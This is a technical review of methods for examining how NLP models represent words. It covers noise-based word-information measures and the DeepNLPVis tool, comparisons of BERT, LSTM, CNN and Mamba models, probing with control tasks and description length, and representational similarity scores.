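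DeepNLPVis also uses the sign of Δsᵢ to assign each word a direction. A word counts as evidence for class q if noise raises the score for class p, and as evidence for p if noise lowers it. If the change is within a margin of 0.02, the word counts as irrelevant to both. Li and colleagues tested the margin on seven datasets and found that longer texts usually need a larger one; 0.02 works well for texts that average fewer than 300 characters.

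This rule treats noise as if it removed the word, which it may not do. Gaussian noise pushes a state equally often in opposite directions, so if the score were a linear function of the state, the average change would be zero for every word. Any average change therefore comes from the function's curvature. For example, suppose a model passes a total of 2 through a sigmoid, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, and gets 0.88. If noise in one word moves the total to 3 or 1 with equal probability, the score becomes 0.95 or 0.73, and the average falls to 0.84. The tool then counts the word as support for p. But the calculation is the same for a word that had pushed the total down, because 3 and 1 are still equally likely. In a deep network, the layers in between add their own curvature, and large noise may well act like a deletion, but the sign is still less reliable than that of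 a leave-one-out score.

The other extension concerns links between words. For every word i, DeepNLPVis estimates how much of each input word j its hidden state retains:

c⁽ˡ⁾ᵢⱼ = MI(wⱼ; h⁽ˡ⁾(wᵢ))

This is the original measure applied to the state at one position. The scores for all j form a context vector. In a sentence with "the original" and "a good movie", each word's state at layer 1 contains information about only that word. In later layers, the states of neighbouring words take in information from one another and their context vectors become more alike. The tool groups neighbours with similar vectors into phrases, here forming "the original" at layer 4 and "a good movie" at layer 7. To keep the display stable, the grouping at each layer starts from the groups of the layer below, so some of the continuity between layers comes from the grouping procedure.

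For words that are not neighbours, the tool estimates the information that passes from one word's state to another's in the next layer:

e⁽ˡ⁾ᵢⱼ = MI(h⁽ˡ⁾(wᵢ); h⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾(wⱼ))

In the same example, the contribution of "good" changes from positive to negative at layer 6, and a strong link from "n't" to "good" accompanies the change. Such links capture information that separate word scores leave out. They don't require attention weights, so LSTMs can have them too, but they need a next layer, which the parallel filters of Kim's CNN lack.

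DeepNLPVis draws the strongest 5% of links, plus any that help explain a change in a word's contribution. Because the cutoff is relative, it draws links even for a model that barely connects distant words, so the number of links drawn doesn't show which of two models connects words more. Comparing the values of e would be better, but these are estimated with the same noise method, applied to hidden states instead of embeddings. They therefore need the same correction for the spread of the vectors that receive the noise.

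## What word information shows in BERT, Transformer, LSTM and CNN classifiers

Guan and colleagues designed the noise measure to compare four models, and this remains its best-known use. They trained BERT, a Transformer without pretraining, an LSTM and a CNN on film reviews from SST-2, acceptability judgements from CoLA, and question pairs from QQP, where the model decides whether two Quora questions mean the same thing.

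| Task and score | BERT | Scratch Transformer | LSTM | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, accuracy | 93.23% | 82.45% | 84.86% | 82.00% |
| QQP, accuracy | 91.29% | 76.37% | 86.58% | 80.99% |
| CoLA, Matthews correlation | 0.611 | 0.156 | 0.130 | 0.099 |

BERT scores highest on every task. The other three models are close together on SST-2. Their scores match 719 correct answers for the Transformer, 740 for the LSTM and 715 for the CNN on the benchmark's 872 validation sentences, so the Transformer beat the CNN by only four sentences. On CoLA, which is scored by Matthews correlation (1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guesses), none of the three did much better than guessing.

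### Words that reach the output layer

Guan and colleagues first applied the measure to the vector that each model's output layer takes as input. BERT's vector lost most stopwords (common function words such as "the" and "of") and kept the more important words. The LSTM and the CNN tended to keep runs of neighbouring words, while BERT and the Transformer kept several separate pieces of the sentence. On CoLA, the LSTM kept almost the whole sentence and the Transformer only a few words.

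Guan and colleagues suggest that the LSTM did badly on CoLA because recurrence makes it hard to filter noisy words out of a sequence. The scores provide little support for this explanation. The Transformer did filter out words and scored almost as badly on CoLA, and the LSTM beat it on SST-2 and, by ten points, on QQP. Keeping most of the sentence also makes sense for CoLA, because one missing "the" can make a sentence unacceptable.

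They sampled 100 sentences from each dataset and counted the words that each model used most. On SST-2, BERT's frequent words included "film", "little" and "comedy", while those of the other models were mostly stopwords such as "and", "the" and "a". This is the broadest evidence in the comparison, but raw counts favour common words. If "the" occurs 60 times in the sample and "charm" twice, a model that retains every word equally well will use "the" 30 times as often. Models that don't distinguish between words at all would therefore produce similar stopword lists. Dividing each count by the word's frequency in the sample would show whether the models prefer stopwords. BERT's list does suggest that it selects words, although "film" reveals little about a review's sentiment.

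The models also build their vectors differently. BERT uses the state of the opening marker, which isn't a word and gets its content from the rest of the sentence through attention. Guan and colleagues tested their method on related models, in which the LSTM took the maximum over all positions and the Transformer took the state at the first position. The numbers of layers suggest that the four-model comparison used the same designs. A maximum can take each entry from a different word, so it may retain more of the sentence regardless of what the model has learned.

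The Transformer's first position has a different bias, because the residual stream carries the first word's own embedding up to the output. In the earlier test of regularisation, the most heavily penalised Transformer retained only "rare" from the sentence "rare bird has more than enough charm to make it memorable." Since "rare" is the first word, its position could explain the result as well as its meaning could, unless that model also put a marker in front of the sentence.

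### One sentence, layer by layer

The layer-by-layer comparison uses the same sentence. In BERT, words such as "to" and "it" faded first, and "enough" faded in the last layers, while "charm" and "memorable" remained. The Transformer did not separate "to" from "bird" but did emphasise "memorable". The LSTM increasingly favoured the first part of the sentence, up to "charm", and lost "memorable".

In all three, the amount of retained information fell with depth, as exact mutual information must, so the order in which information about different words disappears is more informative. Frozenmad's run on a pre-trained BERT partly supports the BERT result, because "to" already had about twice the σ of "memorable" at layer 3.

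*Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) found a pattern in BERT that looks like the reverse. The study took 500 sentences, replaced the tokens that could be changed with the least effect on the model, and measured how far the hidden states moved. The average distance grew at every layer except the last. The two results can both be true, because this distance is in raw units, whereas Guan and colleagues divide the change by the spread of the hidden states, which may also grow.

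Guan and colleagues attribute the loss of "memorable" to the "smooth nature" of the LSTM. That explanation is weak if the network was bidirectional, as in their layer test. The backward pass would read "memorable" first and the forward pass would read it last, so recurrence doesn't explain why this word in particular would fade. The word may have been unnecessary for the classification, because "charm" already indicates a positive review.

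The CNN does not follow this pattern because its filter groups run in parallel, so the width-seven group can retain information about a word that the width-one group has lost. The pooled layer takes input from all four groups and can contain more information about a word than any one of them.

Window positions also affect the CNN's scores. The sentence has eleven words, so a filter of width seven covers five windows without padding. "Rare" and "memorable" each lie in one window, while "than", "enough" and "charm" lie in all five. If the filters give equal weight to every place in the window, noise in "enough" disturbs five times as many outputs as noise in "memorable", and the σ for "enough" is about 2.2 times smaller (the square root of five). Words in the middle of the sentence then appear important even if the filters have learned nothing about meaning.

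### Attributes of "unhappiness"

Guan and colleagues tested word attributes on one word, "unhappiness", in the phrase "domestic tension and unhappiness". They took the attributes from Microsoft Concept Graph, a database of words and concepts, and corrected errors by hand. The score r is small when a state retains the attribute and little else about the word. It fell with depth in all four models. BERT distinguished the attributes best. In every model except the Transformer, "negative emotion" had the lowest r, below broad categories such as "noun". In the LSTM and the CNN, the highest r was more than 1.2 times the lowest.

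A cautious conclusion is that BERT, the LSTM and the CNN had embeddings that placed "unhappiness" near other negative emotions, and that the Transformer did not. The paper goes further, concluding that later layers make more use of attributes and that the Transformer's failure to do so may explain its poor accuracy. But with Gaussian noise, r falls with depth only because σ rises, and the ranking of attributes comes entirely from the embeddings. BERT's embeddings came from pre-training, while the models trained from scratch probably started with random ones, as in the method tests.

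### Changes during training

Guan and colleagues also tracked the information in each layer of BERT and the LSTM during training. In BERT, it changed little, and mainly in the last few layers. In the LSTM, it first rose and then fell. They suggest that the LSTM first learns to pass on as much of the input as it can, then to discard the unimportant parts to improve its predictions.

BERT was already pretrained when these measurements began, so they compare fine-tuning with training from scratch. A curve for the Transformer trained from scratch would have helped to separate the effects of the two. The LSTM's embeddings can also grow during training, which raises σ and looks like a loss of information even if the network discards no information.

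*Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) also supports the finding about BERT. It compared attention weights before and after fine-tuning on seven tasks, and those in the last two layers changed most on every task except QQP.

### Stopwords, pre-training and accuracy

The main conclusion of the 2019 study is that BERT does well because it discards meaningless words in its first layers, makes reasonable use of word attributes and fine-tunes stably. This causal claim is based on a comparison of four models, in which BERT was the most accurate and had these properties to the greatest degree. Guan and colleagues did not test whether changing the number of stopwords a model retains changes its accuracy.

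Kovaleva and colleagues trained the BERT architecture on each task from random weights, a control that the 2019 comparison lacked. On SST-2, the random-weight version reached 80.5%, compared with 92% for pre-trained BERT and 82.45% for the smaller Transformer that Guan and colleagues trained from scratch. BERT's size alone therefore brought no benefit on this task, although three passes over the data may be too few for a large untrained model. On QQP, the random-weight version had an F1 score of zero, meaning that it correctly identified no pairs of matching questions.

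Some evidence also suggests that pre-training makes a model more selective. *Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification* (2022) reused the σ-based measure to compare networks of the same architecture. The student network learned to copy the hidden states of a pre-trained and fine-tuned BERT, while the baseline learned from scratch. People marked which words in SST-2 expressed sentiment, and the study counted how many of these words each network retained clearly better than the average irrelevant word. It reports that students generally retained more of them. The count compares words within one model, so unlike the 2019 scores, it would not change if all the embeddings were multiplied by ten.

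Recent work on larger models suggests that losing stopwords can hurt performance. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder to reconstruct the preceding text from the hidden states of a single token. It worked best from determiners and punctuation and worst from nouns. They then deleted stopwords from the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and the accuracy of four models fell by 3.0 to 6.5 percentage points. When GPT-4o removed only the stopwords and punctuation that it classified as safe to delete, accuracy still fell by 1.6 to 3.1 points.

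These results and the 2019 ones could both be right, because a model could forget which stopword stood at a position and still use that position to store information about other words. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) proposes a reason: common words contribute little information of their own, so they have to absorb more from the context. Its measurements support the first claim, since rarer and more specific words generally contributed more. But a tokeniser may split rare words into more pieces, which could inflate their scores.

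*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) used a more direct test, setting the hidden states of chosen tokens to zero and checking whether the model could still do its task. In layers 7 to 11, GPT-2 could still answer questions when almost all states except those at full stops and question marks were erased, and it failed when only those were erased. In Gemma, the punctuation states were sufficient in three layers, but they were not both sufficient and necessary in any layer, so not all Transformers rely on punctuation as GPT-2 does.

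### Case studies with DeepNLPVis

Li and colleagues tested DeepNLPVis by having two developers use it on their own questions. Both had taken part in the survey and interviews that shaped the tool. The first developer studied a BERT model with 93.23% accuracy on SST-2, the same as the 2019 model.

One sentence says that if a sappy script was the best in a contest, the rejected ones must have been terrible. By layer 6, BERT had formed the phrase "was the best the contest received" and treated it as positive. At layer 7, information from "if" reached the phrase and its direction became negative. In another sentence, "though" had a similar effect on a complaint that a film is static. Many stopword lists include "if", so a BERT that discarded all stopwords early would have lost the word that the first prediction depended on.

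Across the dataset, the contributions of "movie" and "film" fell slowly up to layer 10 and then quickly, while those of "laughs" and "care" rose in the last layers. This fits the 2019 finding that words unrelated to the task fade late. It fits less well with the count in which "film" was one of BERT's most frequent words at the output, though the two measures differ. DeepNLPVis adds noise to a word's own state, and at deeper layers that state has fewer layers left to influence the opening marker. The display also ranks words against one another, so some must rise when others fall.

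The tool was most useful for finding problems in the training data. "Dvd" counted as strongly negative because it occurred in 39 negative sentences and only 14 positive ones. Two nearly identical uses of "superficial" had opposite labels. The developer corrected two labels and deleted two misleading words, and the retrained model then correctly classified eight sentences it had previously misclassified. Adding small trainable modules to the last four layers then brought accuracy to 93.92%.

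That gain of 0.69 percentage points corresponds to six of the 872 validation sentences. It is smaller than the standard error of a single score on a set this size, which is about 0.85 points. Li and colleagues don't report repeated runs or a version with the extra modules but without the data corrections, so their results don't show that the diagnosis caused the improvement.

The same developer examined a BERT that sorts news stories into four subjects. The model labelled about 9% of business stories as science and technology. In a headline about Google's stock market launch, both occurrences of "google" pointed to technology from the first layers. The first occurrence passed information to the second at layer 2, and that information reached the opening marker, [CLS], at layer 10.

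### BERT against an LSTM with pre-training

The second developer compared BERT with a four-layer bidirectional LSTM that took its input from ELMo, which is also pre-trained. This LSTM scored 88.53% on SST-2, classifying 32 more sentences correctly than the 2019 LSTM and 41 fewer than BERT. Pre-training may therefore explain much of BERT's lead over the 2019 LSTM, although ELMo also made the network deeper.

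DeepNLPVis picks out keywords with the score

Importance(w) = log(tf(w) + 1) × Contribution(w)

where tf is the number of times the word occurs. The logarithm makes this fairer to rare words than the 2019 count. With equal contributions, a word that occurs 99 times scores about 6.6 times as high as one that occurs once, instead of 99 times as high. BERT's keywords were mostly common words such as "laughs" and "boring", while the LSTM's included rarer ones such as "valiantly" and "hypocritical". The developer thought that ELMo had helped the LSTM to learn the sentiment of these rare words.

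The LSTM also treated "deceptively" as a strong sign of a positive review, because 35 of the 36 training sentences with that word were positive. Such shortcuts may explain why its training accuracy was almost ten points higher, at 98.28%. The LSTM correctly classified the sentence about the sappy script mostly from strong negative words such as "bad", without using the "if" structure that BERT had picked up.

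In sentences the LSTM misclassified, the important words included names and stopwords such as "with" and "in". The developer thought this confirmed that recurrent networks struggle to filter out noise. But the selection contained only errors, and irrelevant words are likely to matter more when a model is wrong. BERT's errors also involved irrelevant words, including "dvd" and the name "attal". A fair test would compare the two models on the same sentences, including those that both classified correctly.

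The developer then trained the LSTM to imitate BERT's outputs, which raised its accuracy to 89.33%, with seven more sentences classified correctly. The method is standard and doesn't depend on anything the tool showed.

Li and colleagues report no quantitative test of the measure. Their remaining evidence comes from interviews of 50 to 70 minutes with the five experts they had worked with. The experts liked the tool and needed 25.5 minutes on average to learn it. No comparison group worked on the same problems without the tool.

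### Later use of the measure

The four-model comparison appears to have no published replication, and the latest uses of the measure date from 2022. Software may be one obstacle. According to *interpret text*, an overview of Microsoft's library of that name, the library's version of the measure accepts only a trained BERT, so researchers can't use it to repeat a comparison across architectures.

Researchers still ask which words a model loses, but they now use other methods. Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, trained a decoder to reconstruct a text from the memory that Mamba holds after the last token. For the smallest model, with 130 million parameters, the overlap between the original and the reconstruction fell from 98.6 out of 100 for texts of four tokens to 66.6 for texts of 256. The score for a particular token is

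omission rate = 1 − (occurrences in the reconstruction / occurrences in the original)

In news text, the smallest model omitted 50.8% of numbers, a higher rate than for any other part of speech. A model with 1.4 billion parameters omitted 22.7%. Some stopwords were also among the most frequently omitted tokens, as in the 2019 account of BERT, but omitting a number can change a sentence's meaning. Hossain and colleagues link the omissions to how rarely such tokens occurred in Mamba's training data. Their method can't fully distinguish information Mamba lost from the decoder's mistakes, which may also be more common for rare tokens.

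## Reading grammar and meaning from each layer

Word information estimates how much of "funny" a hidden state retains, but not whether the state marks the word as an adjective. To find that out, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as part of speech from hidden states. The language model itself stays frozen, so only the probe learns. A linear probe computes

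p(tag | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

where h is the hidden state, A is a matrix with one row of weights for each tag, and b is a constant for each tag. Researchers train a separate probe on each layer of each model, using the same labelled sentences, and compare the probes' accuracy on new sentences.

Probes avoid two obstacles to comparing hidden states directly. Each probe learns its own weights, so the entries of two models' hidden states do not need to correspond. The hidden states can also differ in size, because a probe's weight matrix can have 256 columns for one model and 768 for another, and the result is a percentage in both cases.

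The comparison assumes that the same kind of probe is equally powerful on every model and that every model stores the property in a form the probe can read. For example, a linear probe would miss a property that depends on whether two entries of the vector have the same sign.

### Three architectures trained on the same text

*Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) compared LSTMs, a Transformer and a CNN, all pre-trained to predict words in the 1 Billion Word Benchmark. In the 2019 comparison by Guan and colleagues, only BERT was pre-trained.

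Each model has a forward part that predicts the next word and a backward part that predicts the previous one. At each layer, each part produces 512 numbers per word, which are combined into a hidden state of 1,024 numbers. Unlike Kim's CNN, the CNN here stacks its convolution layers. It has 16 gated layers, so relative depth applies to it too.

Peters and colleagues first used the hidden states as input to existing systems for four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), labelling who did what to whom (semantic roles), dividing sentences into nested phrases (parsing), and finding names. Each system learned its own weighted average of the layers. The baseline was GloVe, a set of word vectors that ignore context. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better.

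| Model | Perplexity | Parameters above the embeddings | MultiNLI (matched) | Semantic roles | Parsing | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 2 layers | 39.7 | 76 million | 79.6 | 84.6 | 93.9 | 91.7 |
| LSTM, 4 layers | 37.5 | 151 million | 80.1 | 84.7 | 93.9 | 91.5 |
| Transformer, 6 layers | 40.7 | 38 million | 79.4 | 84.1 | 93.7 | 91.1 |
| Gated CNN, 16 layers | 44.5 | 67 million | 78.3 | 84.1 | 92.9 | 91.2 |
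| GloVe | – | – | 77.0 | 81.4 | 91.8 | 89.9 |

All four models beat GloVe on every task, and the differences between the four are small. The LSTMs did best, but this may be because better language models produce better hidden states, rather than because of recurrence. The models rank in the same order on MultiNLI as they do by perplexity, and the same is true for parsing apart from a tie. The 4-layer LSTM also had four times as many parameters above the embeddings as the Transformer.

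### From word form to syntax to reference

Peters and colleagues then tested each layer separately. Linear probes for part of speech were most accurate on the first layer of the 4-layer LSTM (25% of the way through the network), the second layer of the Transformer (33%) and the third layer of the CNN (19%). Their accuracy on these layers was 97.2% to 97.4%.

For phrase structure, the probe received the states of a phrase's first and last words, along with their elementwise product and difference. It predicted a label for every possible phrase in the sentence, and a separate step assembled the labels into a tree. The best layer of each model gave an F1 score near 80, compared with 18.1 for GloVe. These layers were at the same depth as, or higher in the network than, the layers that did best on part of speech.

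The third test, on coreference (working out what a pronoun refers to), needed no trained probe. For a pronoun such as "it", the program subtracted the average state of the surrounding phrase, then chose the earlier noun with the most similar state, considering only nouns that matched the pronoun in number. On 904 sentences, accuracy peaked near the top of each network, at 52% to 57%, with the Transformer highest. Always choosing the first noun that matched in number gave 47%, and a dedicated coreference system reached 64%.

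The results support a shared order, from local grammar in the lower layers to longer-range relations in the upper ones. But the order is loose, because "at or above" means two properties can have the same best layer.

Peters and colleagues also concluded that the embeddings below these layers encode word form but little meaning. They tested this with grammatical analogies ("bird" is to "birds" as "goat" is to "goats") and semantic ones ("Athens" is to "Greece" as "Oslo" is to "Norway"). The 4-layer LSTM's embeddings solved 74.2% of the grammatical analogies and 11.5% of the semantic ones. The Transformer's solved 87.1% and 48.8%, so the conclusion is too strong for that model. The LSTM's low semantic score could also come from its embedding layer, which Peters and colleagues had simplified to save training time.

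### Readable is not the same as used

A probe can identify parts of speech accurately from a network that has not learned to use them, so an accuracy of 97% does not show that a model uses parts of speech. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed ELMo, a pre-trained two-layer LSTM, and an untrained LSTM with random weights that ran on ELMo's embeddings. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy from ELMo's first layer, 96.6% from its second and 96.3% from the untrained network.

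Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that recognises the word "table" can label it a noun even if the network has no representation of nouns. A trained model can also carry information that it does not use. If every later computation multiplies an entry of the hidden state by zero, a probe can still read that entry even though it cannot affect the model's output. Showing that a model uses a property requires changing the hidden state and observing the output.

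### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang measured how well a probe can do by memorising words. In their control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag that stays the same in all contexts, so "table" might always be tag 12. Since the tags have no linguistic meaning, the probe can only learn them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. The table shows results for ELMo's first layer with a linear probe and a small neural network with one hidden layer.

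| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones, so we can learn little about ELMo from its accuracy. Part-of-speech accuracy hardly varied between the four probes, which is a good reason to prefer the simplest one.

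Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Accuracy is slightly higher on ELMo's first layer, but the linear probe's selectivity is higher on the second (31.4, against 26.0 on the first). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognising the word.

That explanation also reveals a weakness of the measure, since a layer can gain selectivity by losing word identity, without representing grammar any better. The second layer's advantage comes entirely from its control accuracy, which is six points lower. Pimentel and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the control task doesn't resemble language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in the control task. The best possible model for such a task only memorises each word's tag.

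*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity gave the wrong result. Its method, which prompts the model for the property, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. That gap made it the least selective method tested, although another test had shown it to be the most selective. Control tasks are still standard, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as the baseline for probes.

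### The advantage of a wider layer

Differences in hidden state width also complicate comparisons between architectures, because the same kind of probe can memorise more from a wider state. A linear classifier can usually separate points randomly assigned to two groups if the number of points is less than about twice the number of dimensions. Suppose 1,000 words each have one fixed vector and a random label, A or B. With 768 dimensions, the limit is about 1,536 words, so a linear probe can almost certainly learn all 1,000 labels. With 256 dimensions, the limit is about 512, so it almost certainly cannot.

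Suppose both models mark nouns and verbs equally clearly for 900 of 1,000 words, and the other 100 are exceptions. The probe on the wider model can memorise the exceptions and score up to ten points higher on new sentences with the same words. The higher score would look like better grammar, even though it came only from the model's width.

Limiting the probe's rank, the number of directions it may use, reduces this problem but does not remove it. For 45 tags, a rank-10 probe has 8,130 weights at a width of 768 and 3,010 at a width of 256, a ratio of 2.7 compared with 3 without the limit. Researchers should therefore report control accuracy for each model, or first project the wider states down to the width of the narrower ones.

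### Description length

A probe's accuracy doesn't reflect how hard the task was for it to learn. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose measuring how many bits it would take to send all the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, sending that label takes 1 bit, and at 0.9 it takes 0.15 bits.

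The easier of their two methods, online coding, sends the labels in blocks. The first block uses a code that treats all tags as equally likely. Sender and receiver then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

where K is the number of tags, t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, and pᵢ is the probability from a probe trained on the first i blocks. A clear regularity makes the total small because the probe discovers it early. An exception that the probe has to memorise is expensive when it first appears, even if the layer is wide. Description length is therefore less vulnerable than accuracy to the advantage of width.

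The second method, variational coding, counts the cost of sending the probe's weights directly. It gave similar results. Voita and Titov compared real and random tags on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
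| Layer 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| Layer 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the code for the random tags was much longer. Of ten versions of the probe, eight were more accurate on the random tags at this layer, though all ten produced a shorter code for the real tags.

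Accuracy was also too unstable to rank the two upper layers. With one random seed, layer 1 led by 97.48% to 97.31%, and with another, layer 2 led by 97.48% to 97.38%. The part-of-speech peaks that Peters and colleagues found could be similarly unstable. Code length consistently favoured layer 1, whereas selectivity favoured layer 2. The two controls can differ because selectivity is higher when word identity is hard to read from a layer, while code length is shorter when the tags are easy to learn from it.

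Researchers still use the method, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). But like accuracy, a short code shows only that a property is easy to read.

### Word properties in newer models

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 Transformers, from BERT to Llama 3.1, for a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense. In English, linear probes identified inflection with about 90% to 100% accuracy at every depth. Accuracy for the dictionary form started at 80% to 100% and fell in later layers, most steeply in BERT and similar models. These results partly revise the order from 2018, because word identity does become harder to read with depth, but basic grammar remains readable throughout instead of giving way to meaning.

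Selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection and close to zero for the dictionary form. The near-zero figure is hard to interpret because a word's spelling nearly determines its dictionary form, so predicting that form is almost as much a test of memorization as the control task is.

Li and Subramani also tried to change a word's inflection. They took a word such as "jumped" and added the average difference between "-ing" and "-ed" forms to its hidden state. The probe then usually classified it as an "-ing" form. This worked less well in middle layers where a model's hidden states vary mostly along a few directions, even though probe accuracy stayed high there. The experiment measured the outcome only with the probe, so it doesn't show whether the model's next words would have changed.

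For Transformers and Mamba, the most direct comparison comes from Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, who used rank-limited probes on sentences that state facts. The probe is a product of two matrices,

W = AB

where A reduces the hidden state to r numbers and B turns those into scores for the possible answers. For a sentence that calls *The Simpsons* a sitcom, the probe receives the state at "sitcom" and has to identify the genre. At equal rank, accuracy was closely matched between the two architectures at all layers. Removing the directions with the most variance also reduced accuracy by similar amounts, although a Transformer's variance is far more concentrated in one direction.

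In the main pair, Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B both have hidden states of 2,048 numbers, so neither has an advantage in width. The task is the weak point because the probe receives the state of the answer word itself and can succeed by recognising that word, as in a control task. The result is good evidence that the two architectures store word identity equally compactly, but weaker evidence about facts and no evidence about grammar. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz note that their probes do not establish a causal link to what the models generate.

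### Information from distant text

Larger differences appear when the probe has to recover something from far back in the text. In *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025) gave models a long prompt containing an answer and probed the last token's state for the answer's position. In one task, the answer was one of 35 key–value pairs and could be in 11 positions, so guessing would be right 9.1% of the time. In the other, it was in one of 13 documents and could be in seven positions, so guessing would be right 14.3% of the time.

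| Models | Pairs, best layer | Pairs, last layer | Documents, best layer | Documents, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Transformers | 94.2% | 78.3% | 68.2% | 40.9% |
| 9 recurrent models, including Mamba | 65.0% | 49.5% | 43.1% | 28.9% |
| 6 hybrids | 99.0% | 92.9% | 60.1% | 40.4% |

The recurrent models did worst when the answer was in the middle of the prompt. On the pairs task, their accuracy in that position was 40.7%, compared with 88.2% for the Transformers and 98.2% for the hybrids. Accuracy peaked before the last layer in every model on both tasks, usually between one-third and two-thirds of the way through the layers. Similarly, Peters and colleagues found in 2018 that their task systems gave the most weight to layers below the top.

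The family averages mix models with different training data and sizes. Mamba2-2.7B and Mamba2Attn-2.7B are more closely matched. They share their training text, tokeniser and number of layers, but Mamba2Attn-2.7B also has attention. On the pairs task, the best layer reached 79.8% in Mamba2-2.7B and 99.9% in Mamba2Attn-2.7B, so attention probably makes distant positions easier to read. However, a model may encode a position without using it. Hoang and colleagues cite earlier work in which Transformers encoded where the relevant information was but did not use it in their answers.

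### The same data with different optimisers

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained their own models, each with about 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens to remove differences in training data. They then tried to predict the last digit of a number between 0 and 999 from its embedding, and scored the predictions from 0 (no better than guessing) to 100 (perfect).

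| Model | Muon optimiser | AdamW optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent model | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | – | Near 0 |

The Transformer beats Mamba-2 with one optimiser and loses to it with the other, so a single training run per architecture would have given a misleading ranking. The LSTM failed to learn the property with either 12 layers or 4, but could learn it once Fu and colleagues added residual connections like those in a Transformer. The LSTMs of Peters and colleagues had such connections from the start, so conclusions about one LSTM may not apply to another.

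The LSTM also shows why a visible pattern can't replace a probe. Its number embeddings had an even stronger period-ten pattern than the Transformer's, but variation among numbers with the same last digit obscured the signal.

### Brain recordings

Most probes test categories that linguists defined. In *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing*, Toneva and Wehbe (2019) instead used brain recordings from eight people who had read a chapter of *Harry Potter* in a scanner, one word every half-second. They gave the same text to ELMo, BERT, Transformer-XL (a Transformer with added recurrence) and a sentence encoder, and fitted linear maps from the hidden states to the recordings.

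In the first three models, middle layers predicted brain activity best when the model received more than 15 words of context. Only Transformer-XL kept improving as the context grew. Toneva and Wehbe warn against ranking layers of different networks by how well they predict brain activity, because each network may organise information differently. They instead varied one factor at a time, such as the amount of context, within each network.

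In one experiment, replacing the learned attention in any one of BERT's layers 1 to 6 with equal weights for all tokens improved the prediction of brain activity for contexts of up to 25 words. The altered versions also did significantly better than the original on 8 of 13 tests of grammatical agreement, but no single version produced all eight gains. Equalising attention in layer 2, for example, raised accuracy from 85% to 93% when a prepositional phrase separated the subject from its verb, but lowered it from 79% to 72% for verbs inside one type of relative clause.

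## Scoring the similarity of two models' hidden states

Representational similarity scores compare the hidden states that two models compute for the same inputs and give a single number for how alike the two sets are. Unlike probes, which can compare models only on a labelled property such as part of speech, these scores need no labels. But a high score doesn't show what the models have in common.

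The scores compare two tables of numbers, X and Y, one for each model. Each table has one row per input, which can be a word or a whole text, and one column per entry of the hidden state. Both tables must have the same inputs in the same order, but they can have different numbers of columns. For most scores, researchers first centre the tables by subtracting each column's mean.

### Differences that should not count

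Two models can contain the same information in different coordinates, so a useful score must stay the same after changes such as rotating or scaling a model's hidden states. Rotation keeps every distance and angle between inputs, and scaling multiplies all entries by the same factor.

Researchers disagree about whether a similarity score should ignore invertible linear maps, a larger class of changes that can stretch some directions more than others, such as multiplying the first entry of every hidden state by 10 and leaving the rest alone. One argument for ignoring them is that the next layer's weights can compensate, as in the earlier rescaling examples.

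Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue that a similarity score should not ignore stretching of the hidden states. Stretching affects training because gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most. They also found that image networks trained from different random starts had similar high-variance directions, so the variance of a direction isn't arbitrary. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds the example of batch normalisation, which applies an invertible linear map and changes how a network behaves.

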